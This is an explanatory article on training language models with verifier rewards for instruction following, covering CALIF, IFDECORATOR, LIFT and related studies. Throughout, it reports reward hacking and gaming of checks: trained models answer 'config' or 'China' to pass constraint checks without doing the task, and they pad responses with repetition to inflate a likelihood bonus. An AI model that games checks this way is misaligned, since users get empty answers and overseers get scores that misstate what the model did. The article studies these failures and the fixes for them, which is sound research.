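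In one test, a user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The original model defined all four but left out the markers. After training, it wrote "!?!?" before each of the four names and gave no definitions. In another test, the user asked what a Python function does and said no word could appear more than five times. The original model explained the function within the limit. The trained model answered only "config", which also passes the check on repeated words.

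The Python case is more worrying because the original model had already met the constraint. Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points on prompts where a model passed both before and after training, and by 2.05 points on prompts where it failed before and passed afterwards. The losses therefore can't all come from meeting constraints that the model used to miss. Constraints on individual words, which were hardest for the original models, showed the largest gains in constraint satisfaction, the largest losses of quality and much shorter responses.

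Judge models may rate answers lower just because they are short, which would exaggerate the losses. But it is hard to argue that the answer "config" explains a function, and a mild bias towards length is unlikely to lower the average rating by a third.

### What the verifier reward leaves out

Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraint and $y$ a response. Yoon and colleagues take the goal to be a response that is probable given both $x$ and $c$, and they split this probability with Bayes' rule:

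$$p(y\mid x,c)=\frac{p(c\mid x,y)\;p(y\mid x)}{p(c\mid x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every response, so the best response maximises

$$\log p(c\mid x,y)+\log p(y\mid x)$$

The first term is high when the response meets the constraint, and the verifier reward is a proxy for it. The second term is high when the response would be a likely reply to the request without the constraint. The verifier reward omits the second term, so it gives "config" and a proper explanation the same score.

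If $p(y\mid x)$ is the model before reinforcement learning, the formula describes the replies we would get by drawing many replies to the plain request and keeping only those that happen to meet the constraint. Most of the replies we kept would be real answers. This method would be far too slow when replies rarely meet the constraint, which is one reason to train a model instead.

An obvious repair is to reward the missing term. Yoon and colleagues measure it as an average over the response's $|y|$ tokens:

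$$\ell(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The reference model $\pi_0$ receives the request without the constraint. The probability of a whole text falls with every added token, so without averaging over tokens, "config" with a log-probability of −8 would score higher than a 60-token explanation that averages −1 per token and totals −60. Averaging removes this advantage of short texts, but the average is no longer the term in Bayes' rule. The derivation is therefore a good reason to try the reward but doesn't prove that it measures quality.

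#### Why likelihood needs a ceiling

Rewarding a higher average log-probability without limit leads to repetition. Once a phrase has occurred several times, a language model assigns each further repetition a probability close to one, and so a log-probability close to zero. If a response starts with 50 useful tokens that average −1.5 and then repeats a phrase for 450 tokens that average −0.05, the whole response averages about −0.2, much higher than the useful part alone.

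Yoon and colleagues tested this on the smaller Qwen3 model by giving a bonus of $0.1\,e^{\ell(y)}$ to responses that earned some verifier reward. In the example, padding raises the bonus from 0.022 to 0.082. During training with this bonus, the average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of its two-token sequences that were distinct fell from 71% to 18%.

Their method, CALIF, uses likelihood as a range instead of something to maximise. Before training, the reference model writes one response to the request with the constraint and one without. Both are then scored as replies to the request alone. The constrained response gives the lower bound $\ell_0$, and the unconstrained one gives the upper bound $\ell_1$. If $v$ is the share of constraints that a new response meets, its reward is:

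| Average log-likelihood | Reward | Example that meets its one constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Below $\ell_0$ | $v$ | "config" gets 1 |
| From $\ell_0$ to $\ell_1$ | $v+0.1$ if $v>0$, otherwise 0 | A full explanation gets 1.1 |
| Above $\ell_1$ | 0 | A phrase repeated many times gets 0 |

The lower bound is meant to keep answers at least as close to the request as they were before training, and the upper bound stops padding from increasing the reward. Sometimes the constrained response is the more likely of the two, so $\ell_0$ exceeds $\ell_1$. In that case, CALIF gives no bonus and keeps the verifier reward only up to $\ell_1$.

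A bonus of 0.1 can matter in GRPO, even though "config" still scores far above a full explanation that breaks the constraint. GRPO compares responses within a group and normally divides the differences in their scores by the standard deviation. When every response in a group passes, the bonus is the only difference, and this scaling gives it full weight.

The upper bound is crude, because a normal answer can by chance have a higher likelihood than one sampled response and lose its whole reward. But the exact position of the bounds doesn't seem to matter much, since Yoon and colleagues got similar results when they estimated them from eight responses of each kind, with a narrower and a wider range.

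The table shows what happened to the smaller Qwen3 model without written reasoning.

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifiers only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Verifiers and unlimited likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
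| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

Removing the lower bound brings back the very short responses, and removing the upper bound brings back some of the padding. A stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model worked less well than the bounds. The strongest penalty Yoon and colleagues tried restored quality to 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only to 23.00.

Across all five cases, CALIF reached 34.64 for constraint satisfaction and 4.59 for quality. It kept quality at about its original level but achieved only 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction that verifiers alone produced. Some of the missing gain was probably not useful, since it came from responses like "config". On three other benchmarks, which use judges and broader criteria, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, compared with 14 for verifiers alone.

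Replacing CALIF's likelihood bonus with one based on a larger judge model's ratings gave somewhat higher quality on both models tested, and slightly lower constraint satisfaction. The judge used the same rating prompt as the final evaluation, which would favour the judge-based bonus on quality. CALIF's clearer advantage is that it doesn't need a judge during training.

### Checking the intent and scoring the task

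An earlier paper, *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025), includes a judge model in the reward. The model checks whether a response fulfils the intent of the instruction, leaving aside its surface constraints. The response earns a reward only if it passes this check and every constraint check.

Guo and colleagues also wrote trap instructions to detect cheating. One asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets and shows the word "title" in brackets as an example. A model that copies the example passes a simple format check without inventing a title. Other traps test for empty list entries, pointless repetition and copied section markers. They kept the traps out of the reward because a model trained on them could learn to avoid these particular tricks while still using others.

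The intent check cut the share of traps the model triggered from 14.53% to 7.60%. In a run where scripts were the only reward, this share peaked at 65.74%. A drift penalty didn't prevent the problem here either. Without the intent check, a model could score 90.0% on IFEval and still trigger many traps. With it, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's IFEval score rose from 72.64% to 83.73%, and its average on 12 general benchmarks stayed about the same. The traps detect only tricks that someone has anticipated, so a low rate doesn't show that the model answers requests properly. For example, the reply "Config" to a question about code might match none of the patterns.

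#### Constraints on parts of a document

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) changes the tasks as well as the reward. Each prompt gives a topic and usually an outline for a document the model has to write. Most constraints apply to a single section. In a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, for instance, the history section must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times, describe the event's origins and discuss its importance. Programs check the first two requirements, and a judge model that sees only that section checks the last two.

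Following the outline counts for 10% of the score, and the average over all other constraints counts for 90%. Goldstein and colleagues write that a response with the right formatting but no meaningful document would score close to zero, but under their formula it could score much higher. A response that follows the outline and meets only the two program-checked requirements in the example would get $0.1+0.9\times\frac{2}{4}=0.55$. Covering the content as well would nearly double its score, whereas under IFTrain it would add nothing.

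Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on IFTrain and on their own dataset, LIFT-Train. During the IFTrain run, the median response to held-out prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps, when the reward had reached its maximum, and to 18 after 390 steps. At step 390, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model answered only "China" and earned the maximum reward. With LIFT-Train, the median stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no response under 30 words scored 0.8 or higher.

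The table shows the change in each benchmark score after 180 steps, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT's own benchmark | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

Each dataset mainly improves the benchmark that resembles it. The last two rows are the fairest test because neither dataset was built to match them, and the differences there are small. Training on LIFT-Train avoided the collapse into very short responses, but the model learned little about the kinds of constraint in IFBench.

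The two datasets also differ in topic and format, and requests for whole documents lead to long responses. Goldstein and colleagues partly addressed this by training on a version without outlines, closer in form to IFTrain, and the responses stayed healthy. The judge is another weak point because it accepted 45 of 78 sections that people had rejected, so a model could probably still earn credit for thin content.

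### Quality also falls without verifier training

Constraints can lower the quality of a response for reasons unrelated to verifier rewards. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave models 40 ordinary questions with and without trivial constraints, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the". The constraints made the responses of seven instruction-tuned models 14% to 48% less comprehensive. Models without instruction tuning showed only small and inconsistent changes. One of the seven, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, was released several months before *Tulu 3*, so training on constraint verifiers is unlikely to be the only cause.

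This weakens the evidence from the leading models, where Yoon and colleagues could compare prompts with and without a constraint but couldn't compare the same model with and without verifier training. It doesn't affect their controlled runs in the same way, because those models were given the same constraints before and after training.

The loss was largely avoidable. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also had three models answer freely, then rewrite the answer to meet the constraint. The rewritten answers kept 59% to 96% of the original length, while answers written under the constraint from the start kept 13% to 52%. Ten human raters, who didn't know which response was which, confirmed that the constrained responses had lost information as well as words.

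The study also shows that rating responses separately can hide the loss. When GPT-4o-mini rated each of Llama-3.1-8B's responses separately, the constraints seemed to lower quality by 3.5%. When it compared the constrained and unconstrained responses side by side, comprehensiveness fell by 23.4%. Yoon and colleagues mostly used separate ratings, so they may have underestimated some losses. Their side-by-side test of the trained models agreed with the ratings. CALIF's response won 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons, and the verifier-only model's response won 222.

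#### Tasks with answers that a program can check

Judge bias matters less when the task has a correct answer. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, start with mathematics, code and factual questions that a model has already answered correctly. They then add five constraints to the prompt, all derived from features of the successful response such as its length or method, so the model has already shown that it can solve the task while meeting them.

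Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 91.4% of these tasks with the constraints added, and most of the other models did considerably worse. On mathematics problems with required keywords, eight models met over 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems.

The constraints don't account for the whole drop. Qi and colleagues also reworded the mathematics problems to make them longer, without adding constraints. Six models then solved an average of 94.6% of the problems they had previously solved, compared with 89.4% when constraints were added. Rewording alone therefore produced about half as large a loss, although Qi and colleagues call its effect negligible.

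They also found that models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics tended to keep more of their accuracy under constraints than models trained to imitate long worked solutions. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks is therefore not generally harmful. In mathematics the program checks the answer to the task, whereas IFTrain's verifiers check only the constraints attached to the task.

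### Measuring the constraint and the task together

To find out whether training has improved instruction following, we can have the model answer each request twice, with and without the constraint, and measure both constraint satisfaction and task quality each time. Doing this before and after training gives eight numbers, as in this invented example:

| Model | Prompt | Constraint met | Task quality |
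|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Request alone | 10% | 6.0 |
| Before training | Request and constraint | 40% | 5.5 |
| After training | Request alone | 12% | 5.8 |
| After training | Request and constraint | 70% | 3.5 |

A benchmark like IFBench would report only the rise from 40% to 70%. In the rows for the request alone, responses meet the constraint by accident about as often as before training, so the model does respond more to the constraint. But adding the constraint now lowers quality by 2.3 points, compared with 0.5 before training. Training has also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 0.2 points.

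Separate averages for meeting the constraint and answering the request don't show how many responses do both. If 70 of 100 responses meet the constraint and 40 answer the request adequately, anywhere from 10 to 40 could do both. That share is the closest measure of compliance, and evaluators have to check each response on both criteria to calculate it.

A judge scoring quality should know about the constraint, or it may penalise a response for an oddity that the user asked for. If every word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, even the best possible summary will read strangely. Letting the model answer freely and then rewrite its answer to meet the constraint gives a rough estimate of the quality attainable under it. Side-by-side comparisons are better at detecting missing content, and tasks with checkable answers don't need a judge. The test should also include a reworded prompt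 without a constraint, so that a loss that any change of wording would cause isn't attributed to the constraint.
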